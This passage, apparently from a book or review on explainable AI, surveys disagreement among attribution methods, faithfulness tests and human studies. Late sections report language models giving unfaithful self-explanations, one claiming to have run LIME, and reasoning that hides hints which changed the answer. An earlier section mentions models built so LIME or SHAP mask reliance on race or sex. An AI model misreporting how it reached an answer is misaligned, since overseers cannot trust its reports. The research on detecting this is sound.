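The team then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input. They used records of 4,937 defendants with COMPAS scores, 1,000 German loan applications, news articles and photographs. For the two tabular datasets they trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of tree model, but ran the gradient methods only on the logistic regression and the neural network. They drew enough samples that drawing more barely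 changed the scores, so sampling error can explain little of what they found.

On the COMPAS data, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but it overstates the methods' agreement here because the data have only seven features and the team compared the top five. Any two lists must therefore share at least three features, and random lists would score 0.71 on average.

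The methods disagreed more on the news articles, where every word is a feature, and most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. For the photographs, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of the image and had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement grows with the complexity of the model, because a complex model is harder to approximate. Complexity can't be the whole cause, since some of the gradient methods also disagreed strongly about the logistic regression, which is simple enough to interpret directly from its coefficients.

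### How people chose between two explanations

In an online study, the team showed 25 people from universities and companies five pairs of explanations each. Both explanations in a pair were for the neural network's prediction about the same defendant. For each pair of methods, the team had picked the defendant for whom the two rankings matched best, yet in 68% of responses participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

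Participants who saw any disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in only 7%. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method itself, such as its theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. In 23% of cases, participants said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

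The paper also reports that in 86% of responses, people either used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do. This figure represents 12 of the 14 participants who said that they met disagreements in their own work. Seven of the 12 had personal rules, such as using a favourite method or one with well-documented software, and five described no way of resolving disagreements. The other two participants measured faithfulness. "Arbitrary" is too harsh for some of the seven, since their rules included preferring the method with the firmer theory.

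Later studies found similar habits. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc methods, most of them academics. Just over half had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47% because it was popular. Only 29% cited rigorous research behind it. When asked about difficulties, 44% said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality. Even so, about three quarters said the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately.

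For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work with language models. All of them used SHAP, LIME or both, and some added other methods, partly to compare the results. Eleven found the methods insufficient for their goals. Some said they struggled to compare explanations because they had no benchmark.

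### What the usual checks can catch

The most common check in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues was to compare explanations with expert knowledge, which 44% had done. This can expose a model that relies on something absurd, as it did when LIME showed a classifier using the word "Posting" to detect atheism. But it can't expose a false explanation that sounds sensible, and it can lead people to reject a true one. If the bank's model relied heavily on postcode, a loan officer who expected income to matter most might blame the explanation method and miss the fault in the model.

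Experts may also expect different things. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports that educators who saw three methods' explanations of students' success or failure trusted the ones that matched their own beliefs, so they disagreed about which to trust. In the survey, 15% of respondents had not checked whether the explanations were correct but assumed they were because they matched expectations.

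Rerunning a method reveals random error from sampling, but not an error that repeats every time. If the bank's explanation program still queried February's model, every rerun would give the same wrong answer. Identical reruns also don't show that a different model making the same prediction would have the same explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports identical scores from ten runs of TreeSHAP on the same input. But when it compared different models that made the same prediction, their top three features differed in at least one place in 77% of pairs.

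Rerunning a method with its default settings also doesn't show whether other settings would change the explanation. For example, one method explains an image classifier by covering parts of the image with a grey square and measuring how the output changes. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing the size of the square moved the area that the explanation highlighted.

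A tool's popularity is some evidence that the software works, because many users have had a chance to find its bugs, but it is weak evidence that the method suits a particular question, especially if most users chose it because others had. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of recent research, reports that practitioners increasingly customise explanations from popular tools such as SHAP and LIME to highlight what matters most to their audience. This may make the explanations more useful, but a bank that shows its loan officers only the features they care about could leave out one that would have alarmed them.

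### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence that an explanation is right if the methods tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each method identifies the right main reason for 80% of applicants, and its mistakes are spread evenly over four other features. If the methods err independently, they agree on the right reason 64% of the time and on the same wrong one only 1% of the time, so an agreed reason is right in about 98% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree, and the agreed reason is right in only 80% of cases, the same as with one method.

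Many popular methods are so closely related that agreement between them may tell a practitioner little. LIME and KernelSHAP both query the model on artificial inputs, so a model that behaves differently on unrealistic inputs can make both explanations misleading. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients can even give identical results, in which case running the second adds no information. This happens in a ReLU network without constant terms when Integrated Gradients uses an all-zero reference. Doubling every input to such a network doubles the output, so the gradient is the same all along the straight line from the reference to the input. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along that line, and the average equals the gradient at the input.

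### The reply that the methods answer different questions

Sarpong and Commey reply that much of the reported disagreement is not a fault in the methods. A plain gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while KernelSHAP compares the input with background data, so the two should not be expected to agree. SHAP variants can differ because they fill in missing features differently. In their view, a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. One participant in the online study by Krishna and colleagues had expressed a similar view, answering that the choice between methods depended on whether they wanted a comparison with a baseline or the model's immediate local behaviour.

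They propose a short protocol for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as the refusal probability and not the yes-or-no decision, and that they divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare the baselines or background data, and how each method fills in missing features.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses more computation.
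4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the earlier steps have not explained it.

The protocol works well on the loan example, where LIME gave 0.56 for income and 0.16 for debt, and SHAP gave about 0.29 and 0.09. Both methods explained the refusal probability using the same two features, and both covered every combination, which rules out sampling error. The difference comes from the second step, because the methods compared her with different applicants.

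To match LIME, we can give SHAP a single baseline applicant from the other two bands. This applicant earns 27,000 or more, owes 5,000 or less, and has a refusal probability of 0.20. Income then adds 0.50 if it becomes known first and 0.60 if second, so its score is the average, 0.55. Debt scores 0.15. Both scores are within about 0.01 of LIME's, and the gap remains because LIME gives more weight to artificial applicants who resemble the real one.

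The protocol accounts for the gap, but it doesn't settle whether the bank's letter should compare her with an average applicant or a successful one. Few disagreements are likely to remain at the fourth step, since two methods that match on every choice compute nearly the same thing.

Disagreement under different choices can carry information about the model, so Sarpong and Commey go too far when they add that it reflects only the choices. With an all-zero baseline, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients must agree on any linear model, so a gap between them shows that the model is not linear. Their survey includes the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, for which gradient times input gives a score of 0.034 and Integrated Gradients gives 0.993. Together, the scores show that raising x from 0 to 1 increased the output a great deal but that raising it further would add almost nothing.

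Other researchers have begun to use disagreement this way. *GRANITE* (2026) traces it to interactions between features and correlations in the data, then divides the data into regions where these have less influence and the methods agree more closely. A bank might learn that income has a different effect for young applicants than for older ones. *XALIGN* (2026) also argues for using disagreement to gain insight into the model, and for visual tools that help users see why two explanations differ.

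### A ten-item checklist

For the protocol to work, users need to know what choices went into an explanation. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a checklist for studies that report attribution scores, and illustrate it with TreeSHAP on a credit-risk model. They do not present it as an agreed standard.

| What to report | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|
| Model, training context and output explained | Boosted trees, probability of default |
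| What counts as a feature, and any changes made for display | 14 columns of the dataset |
| Baseline or background data | 1,000 rows of training data |
| How the method represents missing features | Filled in independently of the known ones |
| Path or sampling design | Exact TreeSHAP calculation |
| Mathematical properties the method has and lacks | Among others, scores add up to the full difference |
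| Amount of computation, random seeds and uncertainty | No sampling error |
| Result of a randomisation test | Scores bear little resemblance to those of a randomised model |
| Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| Known weaknesses in this setting | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

With this information, a bank examiner could repeat the calculation and see what the applicant was compared with to produce her scores. But the checklist sets no pass marks, so a reader may struggle to tell whether a reported figure is good. Infidelity, for instance, is the average squared error when the scores are used to predict how the output changes after someone alters the input. Even a value of 0.012 has a square root of 0.11, so if the output is a probability, the predictions are typically off by about 11 percentage points, which could decide a borderline case.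 The example also omits a measure of stability, although the full text of the checklist requires one.

### Training a model so that methods agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, propose to remove disagreement by changing the model. While a neural network trains, their method minimises

(1 − λ) · (prediction error) + λ · (disagreement between two explanations),

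where λ sets how much agreement matters. The disagreement term falls as the correlation between the two lists of scores rises. It combines ordinary correlation with rank correlation, because nearly equal scores can come in different orders and very unequal scores can come in the same order. The team used the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients as the two explanations, and tested the method on three tabular datasets.

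Agreement rose on new data, and also between methods that were not used in the training. On California house price data, pairwise rank agreement rose from 87% to 96% between the gradient and Integrated Gradients, and from 56% to 79% between SmoothGrad and LIME. On an electricity dataset, the training reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. The networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets.

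One likely reason is that the training made the networks more nearly linear, which leaves less room for the methods to disagree. This would be a real gain, because a simpler model is easier to explain correctly. But greater linearity can't be the only reason, because weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, also made networks more nearly linear and hardly improved agreement.

When a model is trained so that its explanations agree, they might agree only because they have become uninformative. Researchers tested this by adding random features that could not help with prediction. On the electricity data, LIME put random features in its top five 11.8% of the time after normal training and 9.1% after training for agreement. For SmoothGrad on a bank marketing dataset, the share of cases with a random feature in the top five fell from 43.1% to under 1%. These results are evidence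 that the explanations did not become completely uninformative, but a method could leave out every random feature and still rank the real ones wrongly. SmoothGrad also may not have been wrong to rank random features highly after normal training, since a network can learn to use noise that happens to fit its training data.

Explanations can agree and still mislead. Suppose a small model has one risk score for income and one for debt, both between 0 and 1, and outputs the larger. An applicant scores 0.9 for income and 0.8 for debt, so the output is 0.9. The gradient is 1 for income and 0 for debt. With a baseline of zero for both, Integrated Gradients gives 0.9 and 0. The two lists are perfectly correlated, so the disagreement term would correct nothing. Yet if the applicant's income risk fell to zero, the output would fall only to 0.8, because of the debt score, to which both methods assigned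 zero. The user's only warning would be the disagreement with SHAP, which gives 0.5 for income and 0.4 for debt with the same baseline.

The proposal has a more limited use. A bank that is still choosing its model could accept slightly lower accuracy in return for a network that is easier to explain. The proposal can't help the applicant with the model that has already refused her, because retraining would produce a different model. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that they had no true scores to compare the explanations with and did not test whether people make better judgements about models trained this way.

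## Testing explanations against a known answer

Agreement between two methods is indirect evidence that an explanation is right. A direct test would compare the explanation with the model's true reason, but people usually need an explanation because they don't know that reason. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that, without true scores to compare against, most quality measures only roughly show how methods compare with each other. Many researchers therefore test explanations by changing the inputs and watching the model's output. Others build a known reason into a model so they can compare the explanation with it.

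### Deleting the top-ranked features

A deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. In the loan table, moving the applicant into the higher income band lowers her refusal probability from 0.90 to 0.30, while moving her into the lower debt band lowers it only to 0.70. An explanation that ranks income first therefore scores better than one that ranks debt first. For images, a program replaces the highest-scored pixels in steps and records the network's score for the class after each one. An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the highest-scored pixels first.

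A program can't remove a pixel from an image, so it has to replace it with something else. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran deletion tests on more than 15 heatmap methods with over 2,000 photographs, using replacements such as black, random noise and the average colour of the surrounding area. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement.

Even with a linear model, the way a test changes the features can determine which explanation it favours. Suppose a model outputs 3x₁ + x₂, and the input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 3, and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 5, so x₂ looks more important. This matches the ranking from gradient times input. If the test instead adds random noise averaging 0.5 to one feature at a time, the output changes on average by 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. Now x₁ looks more important,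 which matches the ranking from the plain gradient. Researchers who wanted their own method to win could therefore choose the test that favours it.

The altered images are also unlike real ones. If a network's score for "dog" falls after a program blacks out the dog's head, the head may have mattered, or the network may respond erratically to black patches, which were absent from its training images. Picard and colleagues measured how far the altered images were from the kind the network was trained on. In deletion tests, 80% of the score came from images that were still fairly ordinary, but in insertion tests, 80% came from images far from anything in training. Insertion rankings changed little across 11 replacements, which the team thinks is because the test favours whichever method makes the image recognisable soonest.

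None of the usual replacements both removed the information and kept the images realistic. The team generated its own replacement for each network, an image that leaves the features in the network's second-to-last layer inactive. This improved the trade-off between the two goals but did not remove it.

### Retraining the model on what is left

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed another remedy in 2019, remove-and-retrain (ROAR). They deleted the top-ranked pixels from the images and trained a new network on what remained. Because the new network was trained on images with gaps, a drop in its accuracy probably means the missing pixels held useful information.

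The main flaw, as *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) explains, is that retraining produces a different model from the one that needed explaining. Suppose the bank's model uses only annual salary, and an explanation correctly ranks annual salary first. If the bank deletes that column and retrains, the new model can use monthly salary and be just as accurate. The test would then count the correct explanation as worthless.

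The shape of the gaps can also reveal what was removed. If a heatmap covers a bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognise. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a repair called ROAD, which fills the gaps with noisy estimates so that their shape is harder to detect. But according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), ROAD still leaves the result sensitive to processing unrelated to the model, such as blurring the heatmap.

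### Faithfulness measures that disagree

Two reasonable deletion tests can prefer opposite explanations. Suppose the loan model also considers how long an applicant has been in her job, and a short time there signals much the same risk as a low income. The bank computes her refusal probability with different features kept and typical values in place of the rest:

| Features kept | Refusal probability |
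|---|---|
| Income, debt and time in job | 0.90 |
| Income only | 0.60 |
| Debt only | 0.40 |
| Debt and time in job | 0.80 |
| Income and time in job | 0.65 |

Sufficiency measures how much of the output remains when only the stated reason is kept. The probability falls by 0.30 when only income is kept and by 0.50 when only debt is kept. A smaller fall is better, so income is the better reason by this measure. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output falls when only the stated reason is removed. The probability falls by 0.10 without income and by 0.25 without debt. A larger fall is better here, so debt is the better reason.

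Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, but they don't estimate how often this happens. They argue that "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model, so whoever picks a measure has to justify it for the setting. In the refusal letter, "low income counted most against you" could mean that her income alone would have led to refusal, which sufficiency tests, or that she would have done better with a higher income, which comprehensiveness tests. The bank should decide which it means before it chooses the measure.

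Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular measures of explanation quality correlated only weakly, and the method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another. They recommend using several measures and reporting where their results differ. That helps only if each measure distinguishes good explanations from bad ones.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested this on 13 real datasets. They damaged each explanation either by adding noise or by shuffling each feature's effects among its values, so that the effect of a high income might be assigned to a low one. The damaged version should score worse than the original, however good the original was.

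| Measure | What it rewards | Preferred the original, all damage | Preferred the original, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Scores that match the change in output when sets of features are replaced | 98% | 99.8% |
| Max-sensitivity | Explanations that change little when the input does | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | Scores that predict the effect of small changes | 74% | 35% |
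| Sparseness | Scores concentrated on a few features | 35% | 29% |
| Complexity | Scores concentrated on a few features, measured differently | 32% | 28% |

Sparseness and complexity do worse than the 50% that guessing would give, because noise tends to inflate a few scores, which makes the explanation look more focused. Infidelity usually rated the shuffled explanation above the original, and it is the only faithfulness figure in the credit-risk example that Sarpong and Commey give with their checklist. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that the result may depend partly on the kind of damage, but a measure that rates scrambled effects above the originals is a poor test of faithfulness.

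### Looking up real neighbours

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that measures based on altered inputs are circular. If a measure alters inputs and penalises errors in the same way as LIME does, LIME's scores are by definition the best possible.

Their alternative, AXE, uses only real cases. To test an explanation that puts the loan applicant's income first, AXE finds, say, the five people in the data whose incomes are closest to hers and predicts that the model made the same decision for her as for most of them. It does this for everyone, using the top features from each person's explanation, and reports how often the predictions match the model's decisions. If income separates refused applicants from accepted ones, the explanation scores well.

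The team checked AXE on ten models that based their decisions on race or sex alone but were built so that LIME or SHAP would attribute those decisions to a harmless feature. For all ten, AXE gave a higher score to explanations that identified the true feature. A measure that alters the most important features failed on three models, and one that alters the least important features failed on seven.

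But AXE gives high scores to features that predict the output, whether or not the model uses them. If one explanation names annual salary and another names monthly salary, AXE scores them equally, even though the model uses only one. Conditioning creates the same problem for SHAP. AXE could help an applicant predict other decisions, but it can't establish which column produced the decision about her.

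### Planting a rule in a language model

If researchers train a model to follow a rule they chose, they know the true reason for its answers. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this with 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. Each copy learned to answer yes or no to a question such as whether to buy a car, given ten fields such as brand, year and price. The hidden rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the fields. The team kept only copies that followed the rule in more than 95% of test cases.

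The copies also differed in whether and how they explained their answers. Some learned to add a true rationale, such as "yes, because" followed by the fields in the rule. Others learned to add a false rationale, taken from a different rule that shared no fields with the real one. The rest learned to answer only yes or no.

Another language model, GPT-5.1, then tried to work out each rule from ten inputs and the copy's answers to them. It sometimes also received either the copy's own rationale or the output of a method that looks inside the copy. A separate model applied the proposed rule to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of these inputs on which this model's answer matched the copy's.

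| Extra information | No rationale | True rationale | False rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The copy's own rationale | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Reading the rationales worked best when they were true. Otherwise the best method was RelP, which passes relevance scores back through the network using a modified gradient calculation. The logit lens, which reads the network's middle layers as if they were its final output, made little difference, as did circuit tracing, which tries to map the steps of the computation. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the small loss from reading false rationales could be chance. However, after reading them, GPT-5.1 named the false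 rule's fields 21.8% of the time, compared with an expected 15.2%.

RelP helped GPT-5.1 more with finding the right fields than with finding the exact rule. The team used F1 to score the fields GPT-5.1 named, which penalises both missing and wrong fields and is 100 for a perfect list. RelP raised F1 from 62 to 78 without rationales, from 60 to 76 with true rationales, and from 64 to 76 with false ones. Reading the true rationale gave a higher score, 81. To predict the answers, GPT-5.1 also needed the cut-offs, such as the price above which the answer changes. With RelP and no rationale, it matched 97% of answers for rules with one field but only 61% for rules with four.

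The team examined the scores each method gave to individual fields to see why the other methods failed. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but at most about 2% for the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. The logit lens scores depended mainly on the field's identity, so "brand" might score highly whether or not the copy used it. The sparse autoencoders may have failed because they came from a public set that predates the planted rules, and so may have had no unit for those rules.

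### How much looking inside can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any method of looking inside can add to questioning a model. If an evaluator already has the ten answers and the rationale, then

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2),

where I is the further information that the method's output carries about the model's answer to a new input. The proof starts from an ideal evaluator, who works out the probability p that the answer is yes and guesses whichever answer is likelier. Seeing inside the model changes p to a new value p′. The evaluator's accuracy can't rise by more than the average distance between p and p′, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, shows that this distance is at most √(I / 2).

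If a true rationale already reveals the whole rule, I is zero and looking inside the model can't help. Otherwise, the limit allows a gain of five percentage points from as little as 0.005 units of information, less than 1% of what a yes-or-no answer carries when both answers are equally likely. The limit therefore doesn't explain why most of the methods added so little.

It also applies to an ideal evaluator, which GPT-5.1 isn't. RelP may have helped GPT-5.1 notice something that the ten answers already contained. A simpler program's results support this. The program had no access to the inside of the copies. It used only the ten examples and the fact that the rule was a decision tree, and it predicted new answers by a vote among trees that fitted the examples. It matched 77.1% of answers when there were no rationales and 78.5% when the rationales were false, almost as well as RelP.

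The team argues that methods which fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. That seems right for general claims about these methods, though a rule added by brief extra training may be represented differently in a network from one learned in the usual way. The team also had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve on the results. The best beat RelP by only one or two points.

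### Rebuilding the predictions from the explanation

Selbæk and Hammer propose a test that works on ordinary models. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, someone should be able to reproduce the model's predictions from it. In the loan example, the applicant's income on its own adds 0.275 to the average refusal probability of 0.525, and her debt on its own adds 0.075. Adding both to the average gives a rebuilt prediction of 0.875, close to the model's 0.90.

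Both effects come from partial dependence, a global explanation that gives the average prediction when everyone has the same value of one feature. For SHAP and LIME, the test groups people with similar values of a feature and averages their scores. It then adds up the effects for new cases and compares the totals with the model's predictions. The resulting R² is 1 if the totals match perfectly and 0 if they do no better than the model's average prediction.

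Across the 13 datasets and four kinds of black box, SHAP averaged 0.80, partial dependence 0.70 and LIME 0.54. Shuffling the effects brought every method below zero, so the test does respond to what the explanation contains. LIME's average is low partly because the effects it estimates tend to be too small. Rescaling each feature's effects raised it to 0.76.

SHAP did best only because features in real data are correlated. On artificial data with independent features, partial dependence did slightly better, and Selbæk and Hammer prove that no other sum of separate effects can beat it in that case. They estimate that correlation reduces R² by 1% to 2% for typical data, based on artificial data with a correlation of 0.3. But on the real datasets, rescaling raised partial dependence's score from 0.70 to 0.81, which suggests that the reduction can be much larger there.

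### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The same study compared the rebuilt predictors with models trained directly on the data. It scored the classification tasks by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box, average of four kinds | 0.917 |
| Additive model | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
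| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think their results count somewhat against Rudin's advice to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. The black box was the most accurate, and the SHAP explanations conveyed nearly as much about the task as the additive model did. A user could therefore get the black box's accuracy while losing little of what the interpretable model would have shown.

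The loan applicant needs to know whether the explanation matches the model that refused her, but the 0.895 in this comparison measures how well the rebuilt predictor forecasts real outcomes. SHAP's R² of 0.80 against the black box means that the explanation missed about a fifth of the variation in the black box's predictions. An additive model's curves miss none of it, because the model makes its predictions by adding up their values.

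The black box's extra accuracy also comes from interactions, according to Selbæk and Hammer, and a sum of separate effects leaves those out. The explanations are therefore least reliable where the black box has its advantage. If a bank's data behaved like these, the black box would correctly order 917 of every 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, and the additive model would correctly order 900. The extra 17 could be worth a lot to a large lender, but the applicant would get a less reliable reason for the decision.

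The case for Rudin's position is weaker where the interpretable model is far less accurate, as it was on the bird photographs that Enouen and Liu used. The new figures also provide little evidence about lending, since none of the 13 datasets concerns loans. The researchers left out a German credit dataset that consisted mostly of yes-or-no columns. They also dropped a dataset on which partial dependence failed badly for one model, because it dominated the averages. They accept that the debate also depends on whether people can audit and contest decisions, which their test doesn't measure.

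An interpretable model also avoids errors in the explanation software, such as a serious one that Selbæk and Hammer caught while developing the code for their study. For models that predict a number, the standard LIME program stores its coefficients under one label and a copy with the signs reversed under another. The label that seemed the obvious choice held the reversed copy, so in every explanation, features that raised the output appeared to lower it. Selbæk and Hammer have since added a test that runs LIME on a model known to rise with one feature and checks that the coefficient is positive.

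Many common checks would have missed this error. Every rerun would have given the same reversed signs, and a comparison of which features ranked highest would have shown perfect agreement, because reversing a score's sign doesn't change its size. A bank with this bug could tell an applicant that her high income had counted against her. Any provider could test the software on one simple model with a known answer, which takes almost no effort.

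### Language models that explain their own answers

A language model can produce an explanation along with its answer, with little extra computation and no second program, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached the answer. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on entity matching, the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops. They used Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets.

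The researchers asked each model to score every part of the records and to propose a change that would reverse its answer. To test the scores, they deleted the top-ranked parts and plotted how well the model still matched records. They report faithfulness as the area under this curve, so lower is better. They also measured validity, the share of proposed changes that reversed the answer, where higher is better. They ran the same tests on post-hoc methods designed for entity matching. The table gives the results for explanations that use whole fields, such as a product's title or price.

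| Explanation | Faithfulness (lower is better) | Validity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.15 to 0.32 | 0.63 to 0.81 |
| Post-hoc and hybrid methods | Below 0.1 | 0.82 to 1 |

The post-hoc methods had a built-in advantage. One of them, CERTA, copies values from other records until the answer changes, so its perfect validity is almost guaranteed. The faithfulness figure comes from a deletion test, and the post-hoc methods also work by altering the input. But the models' own validity scores show a real failure even without the comparison. When a model proposed a change that was meant to reverse its answer, the answer stayed the same between 19% and 37% of the time.

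The explanations also varied with the wording of the request. For Claude and Llama, the rankings produced by different prompts often had a correlation between 0 and 0.5, and for ChatGPT-5 the average was about 0.6. When the researchers asked how the models had calculated their scores, most of ChatGPT-5's replies described running LIME, with formulas, though several described the numbers as placeholders. Claude's replies described a rule of thumb similar to LIME and stated that it had not run the full method. Llama's replies named different procedures for different records.

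The hybrid method ELLMER treats the model's explanation as a guess. It collects the features the model names most often under three prompts, then tests only those with a post-hoc method. The results were about as good as those of the full post-hoc methods, with as little as a tenth of the computation. A self-explanation can therefore help decide what to test, even when it isn't reliable enough to believe on its own.

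### Whether stated reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can test whether this text is accurate by asking a question once without a hint and once with one, such as a note listing a wrong answer as peer-reviewed. If the answer changes to match the hint, the hint influenced it, and an accurate account of the reasoning should mention the hint.

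*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced models whose weights are public. These models write a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. Both mentioned the hint in 32.4% of cases, only the working text did in 55.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. A user who read only the answer would therefore have learned of the hint about a third of the time, compared with 88% for someone who read both.

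The 88% is probably too high, because the study counted any appearance of certain keywords as a mention. *Lie to Me* (2026) applies a stricter test, using three other language models to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The judges should answer no if the text mentions the hint only to dismiss it or check it independently. This matters because a model could dismiss the hint in its reasoning and still give the hinted answer.

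Planted hints test only the influences that a researcher thinks to plant. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes a more general test of whether the written reasoning is enough to determine the answer, and whether information from the question reaches the answer only through that reasoning. One version compares the answer's gradients with respect to the question and to the reasoning. This works without a hint, but gradients may miss the effect of larger changes.

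Training can also make a model more likely to mention hints in its reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) gives examples in which two models, trained in different ways, both switch to a wrong answer because of a hint. The model trained with the new method mentions the hint, so a reader would know what to distrust, while the other leaves it out and gives a plausible justification. The examples don't show whether the training also makes a model mention influences that nobody planted, such as an applicant's name in a loan file.

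## People judging a model by its explanations

Suppose a loan officer can uphold or overturn each of the model's refusals. An explanation would help her if it led her to uphold the good refusals and overturn the bad ones. Comparing the explanation with the model can't show whether it helps, because that also depends on how she interprets it. Researchers can find out only by running experiments with people, which they seldom do.

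### How few methods researchers test on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count these experiments. The team, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a database of research papers:

1. They looked for English-language papers and preprints whose title or abstract mentioned explainable AI or something similar, such as "interpretable machine learning". They left out reviews and workshop papers, which gave them 18,254 papers.
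2. They kept the 253 whose title or abstract also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation", "user test" or "end-user feedback".
3. They read these 253, discarded 16 as off topic, and checked whether each of the other 237 had tested its method on people.

They found that 128 papers had, which is 54% of the 237 and 0.7% of the 18,254.

The 0.7% is probably too low, because the researchers read only papers that matched the phrases in the second step. The list doesn't include "user study" or "participants", two common ways to describe such an experiment. A 2021 study of crowd lending, for instance, tested 147 people, but its title and abstract contain none of the phrases. Suh and colleagues note that even if the true share were ten times as high, it would be only 7%. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that only one in five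 had evaluated their method with users.

Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't say how many people took part, and many tests simply asked people whether the method was explainable or compared it with an obviously worse one.

### Checking alerts with and without SHAP

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) studies a task that banks face every day, in which a model flags a case, such as a suspicious payment, and a person decides whether the alert is right.

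In the first experiment, 102 students judged alerts from a model that used five features to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each student saw ten alerts with the model's confidence score, then the same ten with SHAP scores added. Accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .346). A non-significant result can just mean that a study was too small, so the team also tested whether the two accuracies were equivalent, and ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more in either direction.

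The second experiment used 13 features to predict whether Portuguese pupils would pass mathematics. The 57 participants, mostly graduate and PhD students, saw SHAP scores for half of the alerts. Again, the scores made no significant difference, but this result is weaker because the margin of error ranged from halving the odds of a correct answer to more than doubling them.

The participants did consider the scores. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw SHAP scores mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see the scores. After the first experiment, the students wrote that they had taken an intuitive explanation as a sign that the alert was correct and had adjusted the model's confidence when the explanation seemed odd. One group thought a probability was too low because the model had treated a capital gain as evidence against a high income. This strategy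 works only if the reasons that seem odd are usually wrong. Fraud analysts might be better than students at telling which reasons are wrong, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Feeling informed after seeing SHAP scores

People often think they understand how a bicycle or a crossbow works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who had seen SHAP scores.

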